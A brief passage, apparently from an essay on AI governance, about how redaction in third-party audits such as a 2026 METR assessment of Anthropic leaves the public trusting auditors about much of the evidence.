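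Even then, the public may not see why the outsider reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If an auditor examined approval dates on the same terms, the public would learn the conclusion but would have to trust the auditor about much of the evidence.
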